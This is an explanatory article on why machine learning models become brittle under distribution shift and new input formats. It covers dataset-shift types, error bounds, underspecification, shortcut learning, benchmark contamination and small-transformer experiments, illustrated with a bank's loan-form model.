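# Brittleness of machine learning under new task formats and distribution shift

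## Task formats, distributions and the ways they change

A machine learning model is brittle if it performs well within some bounds and fails sharply beyond them. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the bounds are usually those of the examples. A model may read one firm's invoices almost without error but misread another firm's, even though both state the same sums. This matters because developers mostly test a model on material that resembles its training examples, then use it on material that may not.

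Lohn (2020) gives this definition in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* but doubts that either half clearly fits neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed on more than one in a hundred pictures of familiar kinds, far too often to meet the safety standards for aircraft and cars. Their accuracy also declined gradually rather than abruptly as pictures became less like the training set. Whether a given model is brittle, and to which changes, therefore needs to be measured.

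### A bank's model and its test

Suppose a bank uses a model to process loan applications. Each application is a one-page form. The model reads the applicant's monthly income, monthly debt payments and the sum requested, then recommends approval or refusal. The bank's rule is to refuse anyone whose debt payments would exceed 40% of income, so every form has a correct answer.

The task format is how a task is presented to the model, including the page layout, the wording, the answer options and the number of turns in a conversation. It does not include what the model has to do. A template is one fixed layout or wording that many inputs share, such as the current edition of the bank's form.

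To build the model, the bank's engineers collect 50,000 past forms with their correct answers, shuffle them and set 10,000 aside as a held-out test set. Training automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers on the other 40,000. The engineers then run the trained model on the test set and count the errors. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

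Generalizing from those 10,000 forms to next month's forms assumes that both come from the same distribution. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs with each correct answer. It is written P(x, y), where x is the input, here the scanned page, and y is the correct answer. If the test forms and the future forms come from the same P(x, y), they differ only by chance. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the resulting sampling error in measured accuracy at no more than about one percentage point either way for 10,000 test items, with 95% confidence. Items from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and items from a different one are called out-of-distribution.

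Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the assumption requires both the process that generates the data and the process that samples them to stay the same. Random shuffling ensures this across the bank's training and test forms, but not for forms that arrive after the bank has redesigned the page.

A high test score also does not show how the model gets its answers. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new, similar pictures. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, because it had been classifying by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. No test on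 pictures from the training distribution can distinguish these rules from the intended rule of classifying by shape.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. For example, the number in the upper right box of the current edition of the bank's form is always the monthly income, so a model can read incomes perfectly by position, without using the words printed beside the box.

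### Which part of the distribution moves

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one a model meets later. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sorted its varieties after finding that different researchers used one name for different things and different names for one thing. Their scheme uses the two ways of factoring a distribution:

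P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y|x) is how probable an answer is given the input.

| Change at the bank | P(x) | P(y) | P(y\|x) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants from a new region, same rule | changes | may change | same | covariate shift |
| More defaulters, but defaulters and repayers each look as before | changes | changes | usually changes; P(x\|y) stays the same | label shift |
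| Debt limit falls from 40% to 35% of income | same | changes | changes | concept shift |
| Redesigned form, same applicants and rule | changes, perhaps completely | same | same | covariate shift through a new format |

Suppose the bank opens branches in a farming region, where more applicants have seasonal incomes. This is covariate shift, because P(x) changes but the lending rule does not. Each form still has the same correct answer as it would at the original branches, but the model may do worse on seasonal incomes because its training data included few of them.

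Label shift is easiest to see if the bank also trains a model to predict who will default. At home 10% of borrowers default, and 40% of defaulters but only 10% of repayers have recently changed jobs. Among job-changers, the chance of default is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or 31%. Now let the default rate in the new region be 30%, with defaulters and repayers each looking just as they do at home. The chance for a job-changer becomes 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07), or 63%. P(x|y) has not moved, but the right prediction for the same form has doubled. (The closing list in Moreno-Torres and colleagues gives an unchanged P(y|x) as the mark of label shift, and later papers repeat it; the arithmetic shows why their earlier definition, with P(x|y) unchanged, is the correct one.)

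Covariate and label shift can occur together for the approve-or-refuse model. The lending rule determines each answer from the form, so P(y|x) stays fixed even if the new region sends in many more applications that the bank should refuse. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, notes this overlap. It suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the answer, as a form does under a lending rule, and label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

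Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. When the bank lowers its limit on debt payments from 40% to 35% of income, an applicant at 38% goes from approval to refusal, even though the application is the same. A model trained under the old limit is now wrong about everyone between the two limits. Reading the forms more accurately would not fix these errors, so the bank has to supply answers that follow the new limit or write that limit into the system.

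Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it rarer for P(x) and P(y|x) to change together than separately, and considered such cases impossible to solve. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argues that most real shifts are mixed in this way. Lending supports his view. A bank learns who repays only among the applicants it approved, so its training data leave out the people it turned away. Its decisions can also alter later applications. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that people in Oxford shoes repay and people in sneakers default. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, though this makes none of them more likely to repay.

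### Why a new format is a special case

Let z be the content of an application (the income, the debts, the sum requested) and f the edition of the form. The scanned page is x = r(z, f), where r prints the content in that edition's layout. The correct answer depends on z alone. A redesign changes f and therefore every x, but the applicants, the decision rule and the proportion of refusals stay the same. In theory this is the mildest kind of shift, because the correct answer to each application doesn't change.

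When old and new inputs overlap, the standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by its probability in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old. If seasonal workers make up 5% of the training forms and 30% of applicants in the new region, each of their forms counts six times. This remedy fails for the new layout because no form in that layout occurs in the training data. The divisor is zero and, as Dive into Deep Learning notes, the weight would have to be infinite. The 40,000 training forms therefore do not determine what the model will do with the new layout, and theorists can bound its error only by adding assumptions.

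The outcome depends on what the model learned to rely on. A model that finds the income by the printed words "monthly income" may work as before, but one that finds it by its position on the page may now report the number of dependants as the income and refuse nearly everyone. Earlier training on many other documents can also help, because a page unlike any in the bank's data may resemble thousands in that broader collection. The losses researchers have measured on real forms vary.

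Experimenters can isolate the effect of a format change by putting the same applications onto both editions of the form. The correct answers are identical, so any difference in the model's score comes from the format. They can't do this with a change of region, because the applicants differ too.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, suits the approve-or-refuse decision. For reading values off a page, researchers usually report the F1 score, because a model can go wrong both by inventing values and by missing them. Say a form has 10 filled-in fields, and the model returns 8 values, of which 6 are right. Precision, the share of returned values that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Recall, the share of the fields that the model got right, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

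F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. A model that returned only one of ten correct values, and no incorrect ones, would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.10. Its F1 would be 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

### Other reasons for a lower score on new data

Suppose the bank's model scores 98% on the old test set and 88% on forms collected a year later. It is tempting to blame distribution shift, but the 98% may have been too high to begin with. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into parts. In terms of accuracy A, with S the old test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts:

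A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is how much the old score overstated the model's accuracy even on its home distribution. Adaptive overfitting or contamination can make it large. The middle bracket is the effect of distribution shift, and the last is sampling error.

Adaptive overfitting inflates scores when developers repeatedly choose models by their results on the same test set. Suppose the bank tests 100 models on the same 1,000 forms, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best model will score about 92% by luck, and the bank will pick it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in ordinary statistics, where significance tests don't account for how many analyses a researcher could have tried.

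Researchers can detect adaptive overfitting with a second test set from the same source that nobody has used to choose models. On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, entrants follow their rank on a public test set for months, and a separate set, used once, decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Where no untouched set exists, Recht and colleagues recommend comparing many models. Later models have usually had more tuning against the old test set, so if adaptive overfitting causes the drop in accuracy on a new one, their accuracy should drop the most.

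Contamination means that test items, or near copies of them, were in the training data, which inflates scores. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training data from the same distribution as the test. That definition is too broad to be useful, because it would make the bank's ordinary random split contaminated.

Training data that are open to inspection can be searched for test items. A search of the data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, found runs of eight matching words or word pieces in at most 0.026% of the documents in any source, and the developers removed these overlaps. Such searches miss rewordings, however. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach its solution. In the training data of Olmo 3, another open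 model, they found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

They also estimated that near copies make up about 4 in 10,000 training items, and trained models on data containing reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at that rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no copy in the added training data. New questions written to the same design may therefore fail to expose contamination, because training on the copies may raise scores on them too.

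When a model's training data are secret, researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on a benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one method, which relies on the order of items in a benchmark file being arbitrary. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled orders, the file must have been in its training data. The method misses items that appeared in the training data individually or were paraphrased.

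*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a few solved examples and one test question, let them keep generating past the answer, and counted the other test items they reproduced in full, word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions. Marking every reproduced item wrong cut the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. The lower score is a harsh estimate, because the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them.

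These detectors can report a leak when the real cause is a distribution shift. Some compare a model's behaviour on suspect items with its behaviour on items known to be clean. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that one such method raised false alarms when the two sets merely came from different distributions. A bank that checked its old forms against the redesigned ones could conclude that its test set had leaked when only the layout had changed.

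Evidence on brittleness comes from several kinds of work. Theorists prove bounds on a model's error under stated assumptions, and experimenters train small models from scratch on data they control completely. Other researchers change the layout of forms, reword questions or rebuild old benchmarks, then test existing models on the results. Hospitals and companies supply records from new places, later years and daily use, where the stakes are real but several things change at once. Trials of remedies also provide evidence, because a change in training that fixes a failure gives a clue to its cause.

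## What theory can promise when the data change

Learning theory gives an upper limit on a model's error on new data, and this limit rises with the distance between the training distribution and the new one. Before sending out a redesigned form, a bank could use the limit to work out how many more applications its model could get wrong, but for a completely new layout the limit is usually too high to be useful.

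### A limit based on distance

Let P be the training distribution and Q the later one. A loss gives each prediction a penalty between 0 and some maximum B, and the average loss is called the risk. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, then B is 1 and the risk is the error rate.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases, where a case is an input together with its correct answer:

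TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

The maximum runs over all sets A and the sum over all cases. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common.

The two risks differ by

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] × loss(x, y)

Cases that are rarer under Q than under P add nothing positive, so leaving them out cannot lower the sum. In the cases that remain, the loss is at most B. Their increases in probability add up to exactly the total variation distance, because whatever probability they gained, the other cases gave up. Therefore

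R(Q) ≤ R(P) + B × TV(P, Q)

Suppose a model misreads 2% of documents from its training distribution. Later, 10% of documents arrive in a layout that never occurred in training, and the rest are as before. The distance is 0.10, so the error is at most 2% + 10% = 12%. (The exact worst case is 11.8%, when the model misreads 2% of the familiar documents and all of the new ones.) If every document has the new layout, the distance is 1 and the limit is 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

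The same formula covers a change in the bank's rule. If 8% of applicants have debt payments between 35% and 40% of income, lowering the debt limit from 40% to 35% changes the correct answer for those applicants. The distance is 0.08 and the error is at most 10%.

A tighter limit is available when the new inputs also occurred in the old data. When seasonal workers go from 5% to 30% of applicants, the distance is 0.25 and the bound allows 27% errors. But each seasonal worker's form has become only six times as common, and no other kind of form has become more common, so the error rate can rise at most sixfold, from 2% to 12%. It would reach 12% only if all the model's old mistakes were on seasonal workers, 40% of whom it would have misjudged. This method gives no limit for a new layout that was absent from the old data, because no multiple of zero equals its new frequency.

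Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, use this kind of bound to explain failures of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They multiply the distance by 2B, which would turn the 12% above into 22%. That constant suits a loss that can range from −B to B, but B is enough for a loss between 0 and B. A factor of two is correct when the bound is instead on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible rule for the new data, because the distance then counts once for the model and once for the rule (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*).

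Zhao and colleagues also add an allowance for sampling error, B√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 10,000 forms and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points. It is valid for held-out forms, but their proof applies it to the training examples. It does not hold there, because a model that had memorized those examples would make no errors on them, however badly it did on others.

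Total variation also does not measure resemblance. If no scan of the new form exactly matches a scan of the old one, the distance is 1 whether the designers moved each box by a few millimetres or switched to another alphabet. Zhao and colleagues therefore score a new prompt by how closely its numerical representation matches that of the nearest training prompt, and assume that the total variation distance grows as the match worsens. This hypothesis is reasonable but does not follow from the bound. A higher limit on error also does not imply more errors, so their case depends on their experiments with models trained on artificial data.

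### Counting only the differences that matter to a model

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, objected to total variation on two grounds. Nobody can estimate it reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect the model in use. Their own bound, for yes-or-no tasks, starts from H, the set of all rules that training could produce. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target:

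target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the model's error rate on the training distribution, which the bank estimates from its held-out forms.

The divergence, d, measures how differently the rules in H can behave on the two distributions. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of old forms and some fraction of new ones, and half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. For example, a rule that reads the income by its position and another that reads it by the printed words would agree on every old form. If they disagree on 70% of the new forms, half of d is at least 0.70.

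The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H can reach. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both distributions, and we cannot expect training on old forms to produce a good model for new ones.

The proof compares the trained model with that best joint rule, h*. On new forms, the model's error is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old forms by at most half of d. On old forms, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. The model's error on new forms is therefore at most its error on old forms, plus half of d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors on old and new forms. If these three terms are 2%, 5% and 1%, the model's error on new forms is at most 8%.

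Engineers can estimate the divergence from old and new documents, without correct answers, by training a second classifier to tell the two apart. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the best such classifier's two error rates. If that classifier mistakes 30% of old documents for new ones and 30% of new documents for old ones, half the divergence is 0.40. Finding the best classifier is usually infeasible, and a weaker one gives too low an estimate.

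The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error in the estimate, which grows with the flexibility of H. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in H can assign every possible combination of answers. A weighted sum of 99 features with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 100. Even for rules this simple, with 40,000 documents from each distribution and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance is 0.95. For a modern neural network, the bound therefore indicates what matters but gives no usable number.

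The bound is still a useful guide. Suppose the bank's engineers first convert each page into pairs of printed labels and values, such as "monthly income" and 3,200, and discard the positions. Both editions of the form then produce the same input, so the divergence is zero and the bound for the new edition is almost the same as the old error. If the network receives the whole page instead, H contains rules that treat the two editions completely differently, and the divergence is close to its maximum.

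A redesign leaves λ small. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the same labelling rule is correct for both distributions and H contains that rule. If the bank changes its debt limit instead, the inputs stay the same, so the divergence is zero. But the correct answer changes for 8% of applicants, and any single rule must be wrong about each of them under either the old limit or the new one, so λ is at least 0.08. The bank could not learn this from its unlabelled forms, because measuring λ usually takes at least some correct answers from the new distribution, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

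### What new forms without answers cannot settle

The bound describes a model trained only on old forms. Another method might also study many new forms without knowing their correct answers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that such a method still needs both a small divergence and a small λ, even when the correct answer to every input stays the same.

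A version of their example uses whole numbers. The training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 999, for which the correct answer is always "no", and the later inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 998, for which it is always "yes". Each available rule assigns "yes" to numbers below some cut-off and "no" to numbers above it. No number has two correct answers, so this counts as covariate shift. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the number line holds almost equal shares of the odd and the even numbers. Yet a cut-off that is right about all the training inputs is wrong about nearly all the later ones.

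Now suppose the correct answer is either "yes" for every even number or "no" for every even number. A learner sees the same labelled odd numbers and the same unlabelled even numbers in both situations, so it cannot tell the two apart. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two situations add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A variant of this construction, with a small λ and a large divergence, proves the other half of the result and corresponds to the bank with its redesigned form.

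The same work shows that weighting the training examples to resemble the new inputs can backfire. Let the inputs be numbers from 0 to 1, evenly spread in training, with "yes" correct up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" above 0.9. The best single cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong about the top tenth. If all later inputs come from that top tenth, ordinary training gets every one of them wrong and weighting gets every one right. But if the correct answer in the top tenth has meanwhile changed to "no", the results are reversed. The training data and the unlabelled new inputs are identical in both cases. (The second case involves concept shift, so it is a warning about assuming covariate shift rather than about weighting where that assumption holds.)

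Ben-David and Urner later found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The number of possible scanned pages is enormous. But most of the examples can be unlabelled documents from the new distribution, which cost far less than labelled ones.

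These theorems don't apply once the bank has correct answers for some new forms. In the framework of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, giving those answers half the weight in training halves the contribution of ½d + λ to the gap, but giving a small sample that much weight increases random error.

### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

The largest disagreement between two rules matters only if training might produce the wrong one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave quite differently on data from other distributions.

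The smallest example has two features. A model must find the date on a form, and it scores each token, meaning each word or number on the page. In training, the true date always stands in the same position and always has the label "Date:" beside it. Other tokens have neither feature. With 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the score is

score = w₁ × position + w₂ × label

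The target is 1 for the date and 0 for everything else. Other tokens score 0 whatever the weights are, so the total squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The model uses only the label if w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and only the position if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Both versions are perfect on every form in the old layout, including those in the test set.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Here both weights get the same update at every step. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, each goes to 0.20, then 0.32, then 0.39, and settles at 0.5. On a new layout, the true date still has its label but is in a different position, so it scores 0.5. Whatever is now in the old position also scores 0.5, so the model, which was perfect on the old layout, can only guess between the two. Training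 on more forms in the old layout would not have changed this.

In practice, training starts from small random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. Both weights move by equal amounts, so any initial difference between them persists. If the position weight starts at 0.3 and the label weight at −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the model picks the wrong token on the new layout. If the starting values are swapped, the model does equally well on the old layout but picks the true date on the new one.

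Real networks show the same pattern. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was nearly equal on the standard test images, but it varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests that used blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions of those images. A model's result on one kind of corruption also poorly predicted its result on another. In models trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, performance on a type of camera absent from the training data varied more with the seed than the ordinary test would have suggested.

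These experiments are good evidence that a held-out test leaves important behaviour undetermined. But a small spread between seeds would not prove that the test determines it. In the toy case, every run that starts from zero reaches exactly the same weights, and all of them fail in the same way. Retraining with new seeds can show that the data allow more than one solution, but it cannot expose an error that training produces every time.

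### Why training prefers some cues

Both the intended rule and shortcut rules pass a held-out test. Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is a pattern in the data, such as grass behind most pictures of cows. The second is training, which combines or ignores features in a way that exploits the pattern. A classifier needs only some feature that separates the categories, so it may rely on the texture of an animal's skin and disregard its shape. Adding more pictures does not help if the cows in them also stand on grass.

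Which shortcut a model takes depends partly on its design. In the experiment with stars and moons, the network that classified by location had separate connections for every part of the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not easily have used location. The usual classification loss matters too, because it does little to make a network use further evidence once a simple cue works. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that networks that rely on shortcuts generalize widely, but in unintended ways. For example, such networks classify some abstract patterns with no guitar in them as "guitar" with high confidence.

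They compare this to a principle of least effort, in which easy cues win over hard ones. But calling a cue easy explains little if the only evidence is that networks have learned it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoided this circularity by setting a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) separately from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

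One study generated artificial data with two cues, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right at most as often but whose signal could be amplified. It compared how much each trained network and the statistically best classifier relied on the shortcut. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less accurate, such as when it was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks relied more on the shortcut. In pictures where the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, making one shape larger had a similar effect.

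To add amplification to the toy case, suppose the position feature has the value 3 instead of 1. Gradient descent from zero then ends with a weight of 0.3 on that feature and 0.1 on the other. On a new layout, the token in the old position scores 0.9 and the true date scores 0.1, so the model is clearly wrong instead of undecided.

Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found relatively little of this bias in linear models, which, like the toy model, only add up weighted features. The results differ because their two cues sometimes disagreed in training, which leaves a linear model a single best weighting, whatever the strength of the signals. In the toy case the cues never disagree, so the weighting depends on the starting point and the signal strengths. In their experiments, a network with even one nonlinear layer showed the bias despite disagreements in its training data.

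Hermann and colleagues also derived shortcut bias mathematically for a very wide network with one nonlinear layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ, where a is the strength of the signal and μ rises with predictivity. In their set-up, μ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85%, so the less accurate cue prevails once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation replaces the network with an approximation and assumes little random variation within each category. Its measure of sensitivity shows no difference between the cues until the ninth derivative. The result supports the direction of the bias but doesn't show how large it is in a real model, and they go too far in calling shortcut bias inevitable in nonlinear networks.

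### From possible failure to likely failure

None of the bounds gives a minimum error, so a model with 2% error on old forms may also have 2% on new ones, even where the bound is 102%. The impossibility theorems prove that a learner must fail on some labelling, but the theorist picks that labelling after seeing how the learner works. At the bank, this would mean that every application on the new form deserved the opposite of the answer it would have received on the old one, which nobody expects a redesign to cause.

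The theorems also assume a learner that has seen only the bank's forms. Large pretrained models often read invoices correctly in layouts absent from their task training, and the toy case suggests why. If the training data also include a single labelled date from a second layout, with "Date:" beside it but in another place, w₂ must equal 1 and w₁ must equal 0. Gradient descent reaches those weights if it runs long enough. Pretraining on varied documents supplies many such cases. A model that starts with weights of 0 and 1 makes no errors on the bank's old forms, so fine-tuning on them doesn't change its weights. Even a model that starts at 0 and 0.6 ends at 0.2 and 0.8, and still picks the true date on a new layout.

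So a pretrained model's performance on the bank's new forms depends more on whether its earlier data separated the useful cue from the accidental one than on how much the new forms differ from the old. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot inspect those data. After a failure, somebody can nearly always name a cue that would explain it, so the theory of shortcuts makes a real prediction only when researchers identify the cue beforehand and alter it. Hermann and colleagues did this with photographs of birds on land and water. When they removed parts of the background or its colour, their networks recognized more of the birds that appeared against the wrong background.

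Broad pretraining does not always remove this variation either. D'Amour and Heller report the same kind of spread on corrupted images for a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images, when only the fine-tuning seed varied.

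## Small models trained from scratch on one format

Experimenters who generate all of a model's training data know exactly which inputs are new to it. They can change one property of an input, such as its position in a line of text, and measure how the score changes. The models are tiny by commercial standards and the tasks are artificial, so these studies can show how brittleness arises but not how common it is in products.

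### The same sum, eight characters later

In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) to do addition modulo 97 from text. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 96. If their total is 97 or more, the answer is the total minus 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. Yudin randomly split the 9,409 (97 × 97) ordered pairs of numbers into 4,704 for training and 4,705 for testing, so the model could not pass by remembering answers. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

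The split is slightly leaky because it counts 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as different pairs. About half of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, so a model that memorized its training pairs and ignored order would get about half of the test right. Yudin's model got 96.8% of 400 test pairs right, so it had learned a good deal more than that.

The network has two layers and treats each character as a separate unit. It represents a character by adding two learned lists of numbers, one for the character itself and one for its position on the 100-character line. In the simplest training setup, every sum had the same format and began at character 0, the start of the line.

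Yudin then put filler text in front of the sum, so that its first digit was at character 8, 16 or further along. The numbers and the correct answer did not depend on the position. The first row of the table shows this model's percentage of correct answers, and the other rows show results for models that were trained or designed differently.

| Training | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 | Average |
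|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format, sum at character 0 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.9 |
| Varied positions | 5.7 | 8.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 71.7 |
| Varied positions and wording, sum marked | 5.0 | 22.3 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 73.7 |
| As above, but no learned positions | 32.0 | 30.7 | 33.7 | 33.3 | 39.7 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.3 |

Random guessing among 97 answers is right about 1% of the time, so the first model was nearly perfect at character 0 and no better than guessing everywhere else. The average of 14.9% doesn't show this, because a model that got about one sum in seven right at every position would have the same average. The average also depends on which positions the tester chooses. If the test included only characters 0 and 8, the same model would average about 50%.

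The model fails because its training data never had digits late in the line. Each sum took up only the first few characters, and the rest was padding. The training error therefore never depended on how the model treated a digit at character 8, so gradient descent did not push the model to treat that digit like one at character 0. The test lines also have filler where the digits used to be, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

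Wording mattered as much as position. The model scored 1.2% when Yudin put the sums at various positions in questions and commands that were not in the training data.

### A repair that moved the gap

Yudin's repair changed the training data and the training objective together. Sums now began anywhere from character 10 to character 30, and the upper limit rose in two stages to 70. Each pair of numbers appeared in four versions that differed in position and wording, and special markers enclosed the sum. To penalize inconsistency, the new objective added to the usual error the mean squared difference between the model's scores for the possible answers in the four versions.

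The repaired model scored about 97% or more at every tested position from 16 to 64. On unfamiliar questions and commands, it scored 80.5% without markers around the sum and 94.5% with them. A version trained with varied positions but no varied wording scored 60.3% without markers. A new sentence also moves the sum, so the change in position probably caused much of the first model's trouble with new wording.

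But at character 0, where the original model had been almost perfect, the repaired model scored 5.0%. At character 8, two places before its training range, it scored 22.3%. Yudin reasonably describes these low scores as expected, because training deliberately left those positions out, but a model that had learned to locate the sum at any position and add its numbers would not have failed there. Varied training widened the range of positions the model could handle but did not teach it a rule that works regardless of position. The penalty for inconsistent answers could not fix this either, because it only compares versions that occur in training.

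The last row of the table shows that the cliff also depends on the design of the network. For this model, Yudin kept the varied training but replaced the learned list for each position with a bias based on the distance between characters. The model scored only 21.4% on the ordinary test, and Yudin concludes that it failed to learn the task. However, its accuracy stayed between 31% and 40% at every position, including the two outside its training range. Removing absolute positions seems to have removed both the cliff and most of the model's ability to add. The experiment used one small network and 5,000 training steps, so it cannot show whether a larger network or longer training would have restored that ability.

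### Shifting letters

Zhao and colleagues tested models that write out intermediate steps before the answer. The tasks use strings of letters and two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A query gives a string and the labels of two operations. The model has to write the string after the first step, the label of the remaining operation, and then the answer. For APPL with both operations in that order, it should write NCCY, the second operation's label, and then CCYN.

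The experiments varied the task (the operations and letters), the length (of the string or of the chain) and the format of the query. The models produced the entire chain correctly 100% of the time on combinations of operations that had occurred in training. The score was 0.01% when they were trained on three of the four possible two-step combinations and tested on the fourth, and zero when training had left out one or both of the operations.

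Those zeros are unavoidable because the labels are arbitrary, so any learner can only guess the meaning of a label that never occurs in training. Only the 0.01% result is evidence about whether a model can recombine operations it knows.

In that test the models always wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then almost always gave a wrong answer. For example, in one published failure, a model trained only on the first operation followed by the second had to apply the first operation twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then named the second operation, as in all its training examples, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

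The opposite pattern appeared when models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other. All the final answers were right, but all the intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that kept using the order it knew still produced the correct string. Zhao and colleagues then paired the second operation with one that reverses the string, a combination in which order matters. When the test again used the opposite order from training, the models got both the steps and the answers wrong.

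Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, offer an explanation that fits both patterns. A model may succeed on a new sequence of operations only because some training sequence has the same overall effect. They trained small transformers on sequences of six operations and controlled how many test sequences had such an equivalent in the training set. When none did, the accuracy of models that gave only the final answer dropped to nearly zero. Two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on as little as 1% of strings.

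Their other factor was coverage, meaning how often each operation occurs in training at the same place in the sequence and beside the same neighbour as in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as coverage got worse, even when the model wrote out the steps. Zhao and colleagues' missing combination has both defects. Moving the first letter to the end twice has an effect that no training combination has, and in training that operation never followed itself. With only two operations and two steps, leaving out one combination removes a quarter of the possible combinations. A score near zero in such a small setup is weak evidence of how a model that has seen thousands of operations in many orders would perform.

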